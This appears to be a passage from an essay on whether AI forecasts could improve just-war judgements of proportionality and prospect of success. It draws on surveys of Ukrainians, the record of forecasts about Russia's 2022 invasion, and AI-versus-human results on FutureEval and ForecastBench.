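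Survey evidence suggests that many Ukrainians see the war in a similar way. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) surveyed 2,580 people in unoccupied Ukraine between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey repeated and extended their July 2022 experiment, reported in *At any cost* (2024). Each person made four choices, each between two strategies for the war. The strategies varied in the territory Ukraine would give up, its political status afterwards, the number of civilian and military deaths, and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Half the respondents saw a version with much higher losses and risks, including up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and a nuclear risk of up to 45 per cent.

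Dill and colleagues found no sign that people weighed costs against benefits. If they had, high death tolls should have put them off more when the political outcome was worse. When respondents could avoid a Russian-controlled government, 76 per cent did so in the lower-cost version and 77 per cent in the higher-cost version. Costs mattered much more when both strategies led to the same political and territorial outcome. Opposition to giving up territory had weakened since 2022, so people seem to treat land and self-government differently.

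The survey measures what people prefer, which does not establish what the war is worth. People who refused every trade it offered might also still accept one to avoid much greater losses. But McMahan gives a reason to take the preference seriously. Responding to Noam Chomsky's argument that Ukraine should make concessions, partly because of the harm Ukrainians would suffer, he says that Ukrainians have the right to decide whether to bear the risks of war or accept subjugation. An AI has no standing to make that decision for them, however well it forecasts the risks. The decision has limits, since nearly a quarter of respondents did not avoid the Russian-controlled government, and Ukrainians cannot accept risks on behalf of people elsewhere who might starve if the war stopped grain exports.

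How much someone values independence also determines how useful the AI's accuracy is to them. If Anna and Ben took a view closer to Finlay's and valued independence at 3 million lives, Anna would need only a 0.9 per cent chance of success and Ben 0.4 per cent. Almost any forecast would then lead both to approve of fighting. Norman and Rodin do not think that political rights alone can justify killing, so even certain success would not be enough for them. Forecasts matter most to people whose views lie between these.

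### What would happen without the war

Anna and Ben both subtract the 4,000 people who would die after a surrender. Judging proportionality always involves a comparison like this, so it requires a causal forecast, which estimates how the outcome would differ if the state acted differently and all else stayed the same. A conditional forecast, which estimates the probability of one event given that another occurs, can give the wrong answer.

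Suppose 200 states are invaded, and allies have secretly promised weapons to half of them. Of the 100 states with the promise, 90 fight, and 54 of those keep their independence. Of the 100 without it, 10 fight, and one keeps its independence. In total, 55 of the 100 states that fight succeed, so an analyst who doesn't know about the promises could correctly forecast a 55 per cent chance of success for a state that fights. But 90 of those 100 states had been promised weapons. If all 200 had fought, with the same success rates in each group, 60 of the states with the promise and 10 of those without it would have kept their independence, or 35 per cent overall. Ben needs 37 per cent, so he would approve of the war if he used the conditional forecast of 55 per cent and reject it if he used the causal forecast of 35 per cent.

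Causal forecasts are also harder to check because, as with Hurka's dictator, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the state fights, later events can confirm the forecast of 30,000 deaths, but not the forecast of 4,000 had it not fought. An AI's record on ordinary forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it predicts the outcome of the option not taken.

Choosing what to compare the war with also requires moral judgment. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, argues that the alternative must meet a moral condition, and *Proportionality and Necessity* explains why. Suppose a government plans a very destructive war over a trivial wrong, and would otherwise start an even worse war with no just cause. The first war saves lives compared with what the government would otherwise do, but that can't make it proportionate. The alternative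 must therefore be something the government may permissibly do.

A second example shows that the comparison depends even more on moral judgment. Two states are considering identical wars, but one would otherwise spend the money on its poor and the other on tax cuts for the rich. If each war were compared with what the state would otherwise do, the more generous state's war would be harder to justify. Hurka avoids this by comparing both wars with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. An AI can forecast the results of that alternative only after someone has decided which options are permissible.

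The comparison must also include effects beyond the immediate crisis. Before the Gulf War, a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait would have required concessions, perhaps over some disputed islands, and Hurka points out that these would have encouraged other invaders. So the alternative to resisting aggression is often worse than the situation before the aggression. The last-resort condition requires similar forecasts for diplomacy and every other alternative to war. In *The Automation of Authority*, a defence of autonomous weapons, Phillips (2021) suggests that an impartial AI might be more likely than people to notice and pursue such alternatives, but he offers no evidence for this.

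### Renic's objection to forecasting success

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI would improve judgments about prospect of success, though he grants that it could collect and analyse far more data than people can, find patterns and estimate the results of different courses of action. It would also be free of fear, the desire for revenge and the urge to go along with a group to avoid conflict, which have all helped to cause reckless wars.

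Renic doubts that success can be measured on a common scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The standard varies so much between wars, and even during one war, that he thinks comparisons with past cases may be irrelevant. But an AI can estimate the probability of each outcome separately. It might put survival at 85 per cent, recovery of the land lost since 2022 at 30 per cent and the return of Crimea at 5 per cent, and people could later check all three forecasts. Leaders would still have to decide which outcome was worth fighting for, as they would without an AI. If few past wars resemble the present one, both the AI and human experts have less to learn from.

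Renic also argues that will, morale and luck are hard to measure. The Global Firepower Ranking compares 145 militaries by factors such as equipment, finances and geography, and a system that relied on such data would miss much of what decides wars. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and underestimated their opponents' determination.

This is a good argument against counting only equipment, but a weaker one against forecasting itself, because the will to fight leaves some evidence. Dill and colleagues tried to measure part of it with a survey, though what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do under fire. Luck does not have to be measured separately, because a probability already allows for it. If a forecaster gives 60 per cent to many outcomes and about 60 per cent of them happen, the forecasts have taken luck into account.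 Hurka, writing about proportionality, calls it a fallacy to argue that people can't measure at all what they can't measure precisely. But luck limits how close any forecaster can get to certainty, which leaves more cases in the range where Anna and Ben disagree.

The best reply to both doubts is that people have the same limits and a poor record. Renic himself notes that belligerents have always overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated their losses, even in wars of self-defence, and that many experts underestimated Ukraine in 2022, when they expected Russia to overwhelm it quickly. An AI that measures will imperfectly is still useful if it is wrong less often than the people who would otherwise decide. Renic warns that its errors might be as bad as theirs and harder to find, because nobody can see how it reached its answer. That is a serious problem with a new system, but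 less so once people have checked hundreds of its forecasts against what happened.

Renic also worries that AI would narrow the questions leaders ask, and the human record does not resolve this. Even an AI that made perfect military forecasts could encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering problem. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory over Muammar Gaddafi's government was never in doubt, and an AI would have confirmed this. The more important question was what would happen afterwards, when the country fell apart and slave markets appeared on its coast. Renic argues that success should mean achieving a just peace, and that deciding what counts as a just peace and what sacrifices it justifies is a moral and political matter.

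His examples do not show that AI would make this more common, since officials in Vietnam and Libya asked narrow questions without it. An AI could widen the discussion if a minister asked how likely Libya was to have a working government in five years. But someone has to think of asking, and a single percentage for "success" makes such questions easier to overlook. Renic recommends keeping enough time in the process for legal, political and moral deliberation, even if this is inefficient. It would also help if the AI reported the chance of each named outcome and the expected deaths in each group, and let the people using it decide how much weight to give each. Anna and Ben could then see that their dispute was about the invading soldiers.

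### Small chances of a much larger war

Renic extends his argument to limited force, such as a missile strike or a no-fly zone, where the main danger is that it will escalate into war. He accepts that AI could help predict an adversary's response, and that a system without panic or rage might help prevent escalation. But he worries that working closely with AI could strengthen action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. He cites a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that selects targets, often spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Renic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The personnel were choosing targets in an existing war, so the case is better evidence of hasty approval than of a greater readiness to start wars.

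Even a very small chance of escalation can make a war disproportionate. McMahan thinks that the risk of nuclear war clearly rules out direct NATO intervention in Ukraine, even though the resulting deaths would be partly Russia's fault. In the invented example, Ben's count puts the war's expected benefit 7,000 lives above its net harm. If fighting also added a 0.07 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 million people, the expected deaths would cancel that difference. A 1 per cent chance would add 100,000 expected deaths and make the war disproportionate by a wide margin, even if Ben still counted no invading soldiers.

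So Ben needs an AI that can tell a chance of 0.01 per cent from a chance of 1 per cent, and an ordinary forecasting record is little evidence that it can. If no nuclear war happens, the higher forecast adds only about 0.0001 to the squared error on that question. Giving 55 per cent instead of 60 per cent to an ordinary event that then happens adds more than 400 times as much. A system could therefore have the best Brier score of any forecaster and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the risk that matters most. Human advisers have no better record, because no war between nuclear-armed states has ever become a nuclear war.

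## How people forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and its outcome

Judging a war's prospect of success requires a forecast of how the war will go, and many people published one around the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Their record is evidence about human judgment, not a test of AI. Many of them forecast first whether Russia would invade and then how the invasion would go, so their record gives some idea of whether skill at one question about a war carries over to the next.

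### Whether Russia would invade

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how American and British intelligence came to expect an invasion. By October 2021 the Americans had detailed information on Russia's plans and thought a major attack likely. In December they expected that Russia could put up to 175,000 troops on the border and would attack early in 2022. British officials noticed that units sent to Belarus for an exercise stayed there afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. Later the Russians moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border.

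The agencies had more trouble predicting the date. Officials thought an attack was likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Well into January, American officials still believed that President Vladimir Putin had not decided whether to invade. Just under a week before Russia invaded on 24 February, Biden said he was convinced that an attack would come within days.

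Forecasters without secret information became confident of an invasion more slowly. The website Metaculus lets anyone submit probabilities and combines them into one forecast. According to the site's own history, *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the forecast chance of an invasion rose from 35 per cent on 12 December to 52 per cent on 18 January, 65 per cent on 12 February, 75 per cent on 19 February and 89 per cent on 22 February.

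Other records have Metaculus at 44 per cent on 31 January and 49 per cent on 2 February, after it had supposedly passed 50. The records probably differ because the site published two forecasts, the community median and one that gave more weight to people with better track records. About six days before the invasion, the median was 79 per cent and the weighted forecast was 65 per cent. A commenter on *Predicting a global catastrophe*, a post about these forecasts, pointed out that the weighted forecast had still been below 50 when the median was above it. The median may also have dipped in late January, while the United States and Russia were holding talks. Giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records produced a worse forecast on this question.

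Even the Metaculus community's forecast was late. *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) shows a "baseline score" of −6.1 for the community, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores zero. The community was right in the last few weeks, but its forecast had been below 50 per cent for too much of the winter.

Some other crowds did worse. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the probability was 36 per cent on 14 February and barely reached 50 per cent before the invasion. On Insight Prediction, a real-money market, it was only 78 per cent on the eve of the war. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the market's founder, who attributed this partly to a single rich trader buying most of the bets against an invasion. The final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) was 89 per cent.

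Superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have scored unusually well, had no clear advantage. Commenters on *Predicting a global catastrophe* found that superforecasters at the company Good Judgment gave an invasion a lower probability than Metaculus did almost throughout, though they may have reached 99 per cent slightly sooner. One superforecaster, Robert de Neufville, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that in January he had thought "probably not", because an invasion made no sense to him. Clay Graubard, another forecaster in the interview, put the probability at 62 per cent around 1 January, 88 per cent at the start of February and 99 per cent three or four days before the invasion. By the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question.

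These forecasts concern different events. RAND's question required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, while a much smaller operation could have settled the Metaculus question. On 11 February, forecasters on Metaculus gave only an 8 per cent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year. Most of those who expected an invasion must have expected something more limited, so the 65 per cent forecast of 12 February overstates how many of them foresaw the war that followed.

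### Why so many people doubted the warnings

*Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviews what experts wrote between late 2021 and the invasion, and finds that most thought a full-scale invasion improbable. These experts usually argued that leaders weigh what they could lose against what they could gain. They expected Putin not to order an invasion because it would bring Russia long fighting, sanctions and isolation, which would weaken his hold on power.

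Driedger and Polianskii, who had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, point out that the experts were right that invading would do Russia enormous harm. The Russian government had plenty of information suggesting this. But the experts missed how willing the government had become to take risks, and how sure it was of its own mistaken estimates. Russian officials who later defected described a culture of telling superiors what they seemed to want to hear.

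French military intelligence made much the same mistake as the experts. It had followed the Russian build-up closely, but it thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It changed its mind only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from France's allies. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told the director of the CIA that there would be no invasion. He was in Ukraine when the invasion began, and according to *Der Spiegel*'s sources, special forces had to get him out.

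Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought an invasion would be irrational, but he had reasons to play down the threat whatever he believed. The war scare was damaging the economy, and he feared that if people panicked and fled, Russia would find the country easier to take. A threatened government's public statements are therefore not reliable evidence of what it expects. Oleksiy Arestovych, an adviser to Zelensky's government, later said that the leadership had known the date and kept it quiet, but Gustafson and his colleagues report evidence that makes this doubtful. An intelligence adviser close to Zelensky said that he had believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. The army prepared mainly for an attack in the Donbas, in the east, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, so the Russians there outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1 at the start.

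### The expectation that Kyiv would fall in days

The CIA and MI6, which foresaw the invasion, also assumed that a swift Russian takeover was inevitable, according to a Taipei Times account (2026) based on more than 100 interviews. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, remembered hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

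On Metaculus, the probability that Kyiv would fall by 1 April reached 90 per cent on the first day of the war. By 28 February it was 69 per cent, after a defiant speech by Zelensky and reports that the Ukrainians had beaten back Russian paratroopers. According to *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), it was 14 per cent two weeks later. Kyiv never fell, and the Russians soon withdrew from the north of the country.

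The fullest study of the mistake, Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), draws on 181 published pieces of analysis, mostly from think tanks and major media, and finds that experts on the Russian military were nearly unanimous. They greatly overestimated Russia, hardly considered that Ukraine might resist effectively, and were very confident. *The Economist* wrote that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. Those who disagreed tended to be outsiders, such as retired officers who had helped train the Ukrainian army after 2014.

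In the study's foreword, the historian Hew Strachan lists eight assumptions behind the consensus. Several of them relied on things that were easy to count. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But Russia put only about 175,000 men on the border, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, and much of the land around Kyiv was waterlogged forest that kept its armoured columns on the roads. Ukraine's size was a bigger problem for an attacker with so few men than for the defenders, but analysts saw it as a weakness of the defence. They also tended to discount Ukrainian soldiers' eight years of fighting in the Donbas.

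Strachan also accuses the Americans of imagining that Russia would fight as they would, with a cyberattack and then an overwhelming air campaign. Graubard told 80,000 Hours that the Americans and their allies had fired 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in one day, while Russia took 10 to 12 days to fire as many at Ukraine.

Perhaps the most avoidable failure was in Britain, where officers who had trained Ukrainian troops wrote reports on their work. The government filed these under defence engagement, and they never reached the people who assessed how a war would go. A human or AI analyst who read everything could have corrected this.

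### Whether a better estimate was possible

Renz, who studies the Russian military, had already answered an earlier version of these criticisms in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). She denies that specialists all expected a quick Russian victory or that they were mainly to blame for that expectation. She blames politicians and pundits who ignored the Russian army until it took Crimea in 2014 and then came to see Putin as a master strategist. Specialists had warned them against this. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia was now the greater danger.

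Part of this disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Renz means people who read Russian and have studied the Russian army for a long time, in most cases since before 2014, while Cohen and O'Brien's collection includes a lot of press commentary. Her evidence is largely cautious writing about Russia's weaknesses, much of it years old by 2022. It shows that specialists knew about poor logistics, corruption and low morale, but few of them seem to have concluded that Kyiv would hold.

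Renz thinks this last step may stay unreliable however good the analysts are. Morale and leadership are hard to measure, as Renic also argues, and they change with the circumstances. The Russian army had problems with both when it took Crimea and fought in Syria, but it still achieved its aims. She compares the case to the fall of the Soviet Union. Scholars had documented most of the system's weaknesses but could not tell from them that it would collapse in 1991. The result of a war also depends on chance and on what the other side does, so the same army can succeed in one war and fail in the next.

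This is a reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 90 per cent. If nobody can tell how morale will hold up under fire, a forecaster should give a probability closer to 50 per cent. The experts' certainty is harder to defend than their errors, and Cohen and O'Brien agree with her on this, since they also end by asking for humility about the uncertainties of war.

### What the scores show

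Brier scores put these forecasts on one scale, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25.

| Forecast on Metaculus | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia invades (18 January) | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| Russia invades (22 February) | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Kyiv falls by 1 April (peak, 24 February) | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Kyiv falls by 1 April (28 February) | 69% | No | 0.48 |
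| Three of six big cities fall by 1 June (28 February) | 71% | No | 0.50 |

So within two days the same crowd, using the same method, went from a nearly perfect score to a terrible one.

It would be easy to read too much into this. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will still see one in ten of her 90 per cent forecasts fail, and the forecast about Kyiv might have been one of those. The last three rows are also hardly separate tests, because anything that saved Kyiv made it less likely that the other cities would fall. (Mariupol and Kherson did fall, so the cities forecast was one city away from coming true.)

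The invasion is also weak evidence about which forecaster to trust about the next war. Suppose one forecaster gave the invasion a 65 per cent chance and another gave it 40 per cent, and someone thought beforehand that the two estimates were equally likely to be the better one. Once Russia had invaded, she should be 65 ÷ (65 + 40), or about 62 per cent, confident that the first was better.

The 181 mistaken articles are not 181 independent pieces of evidence against experts, because they were all about one war and many of their authors took their ideas from one another. The reasoning behind the consensus is better evidence against it, because the experts made specific claims about Russian air power, cyberattacks and troop numbers that can each be checked separately.

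Some of the forecasts will never be scored, because even a concrete question can turn out to have no agreed answer. On Metaculus, the probability for *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* rose from 8 per cent on 11 February to 97 per cent once the invasion had begun, but the question resolved as "Ambiguous".

### Right about one question and wrong about the other

American and British intelligence predicted the invasion but misjudged how it would go, as did several well-known commentators. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, correctly expected Putin to invade but predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, put the chance of an invasion at 65 per cent on 2 February, when the forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 49 per cent, and at 95 per cent just before it happened. But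 he expected much less fighting than there was, and no insurgency, partly because he thought Ukrainians had too few children to accept heavy losses. He wrote afterwards that this may have been motivated reasoning, since he regards low birth rates as a sign of moral decline.

The military strategist Edward Luttwak made the opposite mistake. He repeatedly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, which almost nobody else was saying, but he was just as certain that Putin would therefore not try. French military intelligence also failed to expect the invasion, though it was right about how much invading would harm Russia.

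This pattern may have less to do with skill than with how both forecasts depend on an estimate of Russia's strength. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Russia will invade if it can win quickly, but only a 30 per cent chance if the war would be hard. If she is 75 per cent sure that Russia can win quickly, she should put the chance of an invasion at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 68 per cent. A colleague who reasons the same way but is only 25 per cent sure of a quick victory should say about 43 per cent. She looks like the better forecaster when Russia invades and he does when Kyiv holds, even though they disagreed only about how strong Russia was.

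By Bayes' rule, the invasion should also make both of them more confident of a quick Russian victory, raising her confidence from 75 to 89 per cent and his from 25 to 47. This makes sense if a government that starts a war probably knows how it will go, but Putin's government did not. Its troops had supplies for about four days and had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. To get both questions right, a forecaster had to predict that the war would go badly for Russia and that Putin would expect it to go well.

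Karlin, Hanania and Luttwak are not a random sample, and they are too few to establish how often people who are good at predicting whether a war will start are also good at predicting how it will go. Graubard, who did best on the invasion, said that the scale of Western help had surprised him more than the Russian army's performance. De Neufville, who had first doubted the invasion, expected Ukraine to hold out for longer than some people thought, but did not expect Kyiv to hold indefinitely. The record does show that correctly predicting the start of a war is not enough reason to trust someone's forecast of its course.

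### What the forecasts meant for judging each side

People could condemn the invasion without forecasting its outcome. Ukraine had not attacked Russia and was not about to, so Russia had no just cause, whether or not its army would reach Kyiv. Putin claimed that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. Anyone who took this claim seriously would have had to investigate what had already happened there, which didn't require predicting how the war would turn out.

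Ukraine's defence was different for anyone who thinks that a just war needs a reasonable prospect of success. On the first day, the Metaculus forecast left Kyiv a 10 per cent chance of holding until April. Ben, the judge in the invented example who needed at least a 37 per cent chance of success, would have had to call the defence disproportionate if he had used that number. He would have said the same on 28 February, at 31 per cent, and approved of the defence by 14 March, at 86 per cent. Ukraine's cause was exactly as just on the first date as on the last. (Holding Kyiv is not quite the same as staying independent, because the government could have fought on from elsewhere, but losing the capital would have made it much harder.)

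Ben could say that he judged correctly on the evidence he had. A better forecast would have helped him, but it would not have changed the judgement of someone who thought it was permissible for Ukraine to fight with a 10 per cent chance of success.

The forecasts of deaths were too low. Before the invasion, American officials expected it to kill 25,000 to 50,000 civilians, 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* puts Russian military deaths alone at up to 450,000 by 2026, which is 45 times the officials' highest figure for Russian soldiers. The officials probably had a short war in mind, so this was partly the same mistake as expecting Kyiv to fall. But underestimating deaths made Ukraine's defence look less deadly than it proved to be, while expecting Kyiv to fall made it look more hopeless. The error about Russian deaths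 matters more if those deaths count against the defence, as they do for Anna but not for McMahan.

Pessimism about Ukraine's chances may also have done harm. Cohen and O'Brien argue that it restricted military aid before the invasion, because people who expected Ukraine to lose at once saw no point in arming it. In January 2022 *Foreign Policy* ran an article headlined "The West's Weapons Won't Make Any Difference to Ukraine". Renz notes that it is hard to verify in hindsight whether governments would otherwise have sent more. Either way, a government deciding whether to send weapons needs a forecast of how they would change the outcome. If Ukraine's chance of survival is 20 per cent without Western weapons and 60 per cent with them, a minister who hears only the first number may refuse to send any, which would make Ukraine's defeat more likely.

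## Forecasting contests between AI systems and skilled people

The forecasts about Ukraine concern a single war, and people made nearly all of them. To find out whether AI is better than people at factual analysis, researchers need many questions that both AI systems and skilled people answer. Several organisations now run contests with such questions. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people in these contests. Most of the questions are about public events in the next few weeks or months.

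### Why contests ask about the future

Asking a current model whether Kyiv would fall in 2022 would test only its recall, because its training data describe what happened. Researchers can instead ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. But newer models have later cutoffs, so a fixed list of such questions soon becomes outdated. A model that can search the web may also find an article that reports the outcome.

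One way to limit these leaks is to have AI agents research past questions using a frozen copy of the web, as in a test described by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, filtered search results by date, had a language model remove any that gave the answer away, and blocked the pages that settled each question. An audit put the remaining leakage at about 1.5 per cent. When Murphy let the system see later information, its score on questions from prediction markets rose from about 84 to 91 out of 100, so leaks can make a forecaster look better than it is.

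A prospective contest asks about events that have not happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. Because the organisers have to wait for the outcomes, they prefer questions that will resolve soon.

In FutureEval, a series of contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the AI entrants are bots, programs that typically search for news, get a probability from one or more language models and submit the result. In the season that began in January 2026, Metaculus released a question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. Ten professional forecasters, picked by Metaculus for their past accuracy, had three days for each of the 99 scored questions they shared with the bots. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots.

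Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer, so a bot that gets onto the team by luck has no advantage in the contest.

### How close the results are

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b ÷ h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 50 per cent and the professionals 60 per cent, the bots score about −18. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

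| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer season. This is like the difference between giving 60 per cent and 59.8 per cent to an event that happens, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 was like the difference between 60 and 49 per cent. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

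A high p-value does not prove that two teams are equal, because a contest with only five questions would probably produce one even if the teams were unequal. The confidence interval for spring 2026 is better evidence. Even its lower end, −4.87, is far from the 2024 and 2025 averages, so the bots had almost certainly closed most of the gap.

The best individual people still beat the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four of them did. The bots also varied widely in quality. Wilson combined all 274 summer bots into one team, which scored −12.08 against the professionals. A defence ministry that bought an average system would not get the accuracy of the top ten bots.

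Metaculus also runs the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

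Robert de Neufville, the superforecaster who had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). But he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a direct contest. Fifty questions also leave a lot of room for luck. His opinion is somewhat more credible because he changed his mind, though he now works with Preseen.

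### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The other main contest, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compares AI systems with superforecasters using a regularly updated set of questions. Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events.

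In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A real but modest gap could also plausibly produce the last three values. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

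The systems did best on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

The superforecasters' scores are old, however. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 where the market scored 0.100, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system has a slightly better adjusted score of −0.022, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

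This adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some questions than on others and the two groups answered different mixes of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do best against the market when its price is near 50 per cent. But correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison much.

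Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects to the baseline. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although a randomised trial had found that teams do better than individuals. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it seems not to have published any results by early December.

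These are good reasons to distrust the exact ranking on ForecastBench, but they don't explain the results of FutureEval. Each season, the professionals there answer the same questions as the bots, with three days for each question and a chance to discuss it. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests, where the professionals led AI "by a large margin", but that lead had almost disappeared in both 2026 seasons.

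### Whether the questions favour machines

Many superforecasters expected AI to pass their ForecastBench score early, partly because so many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey report that contrasts these with geopolitical questions, for which data are sparse and depend on context. Even some prediction-market questions can be answered largely from data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

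Looking things up is still a large part of forecasting and intelligence work. de Neufville says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgment because they have no time for a full analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Such research would help less in working out what Putin privately believed about his chances in Ukraine, if nobody had written it down.

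### Luck among many entries

ForecastBench has tested hundreds of AI entries, so some may rank high by luck. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, but each had an independent 5 per cent chance of outscoring them, at least one would do so 64 per cent of the time.

Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, were more accurate than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none was. Without the correction, the two best results belonged to Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out in public. That only partly justifies leaving it out for Cassi, because the Institute singled out Cassi's system for doing well on the leaderboard, and the later test presumably included many of the same results.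 FutureEval handles this problem better by choosing its bots on one set of questions and testing them on another.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the prediction site's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is still a good forecast. Good Judgment cites the Institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that mostly repeats the market price can score well without much forecasting ability of its own.

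Dominus calculated the score of a forecaster who just repeated the price. Scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
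| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's own models, which lack the tools that outside entrants may use, did hardly better than a coin toss when they weren't given the price. When they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying the price would have.

The superforecasters saw the market price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36 per cent was "about right", so their comparison with Cassi's system is fair in this respect. Some AI systems do improve on the market price. In Murphy's test on 400 questions from late 2025, his system scored 85.2 on market questions, compared with 81.5 for the price alone. A version of his system without the price scored 77.1. Murphy tested his own system on past events, so this is weaker evidence than a win in a prospective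 contest, but it shows that an AI with good search tools can forecast reasonably well without a market.

This matters for decisions about war because a cabinet secretly considering an invasion has no prediction-market price to give its AI. Even when there is a price, it may be a poor forecast, as Insight Prediction's was on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
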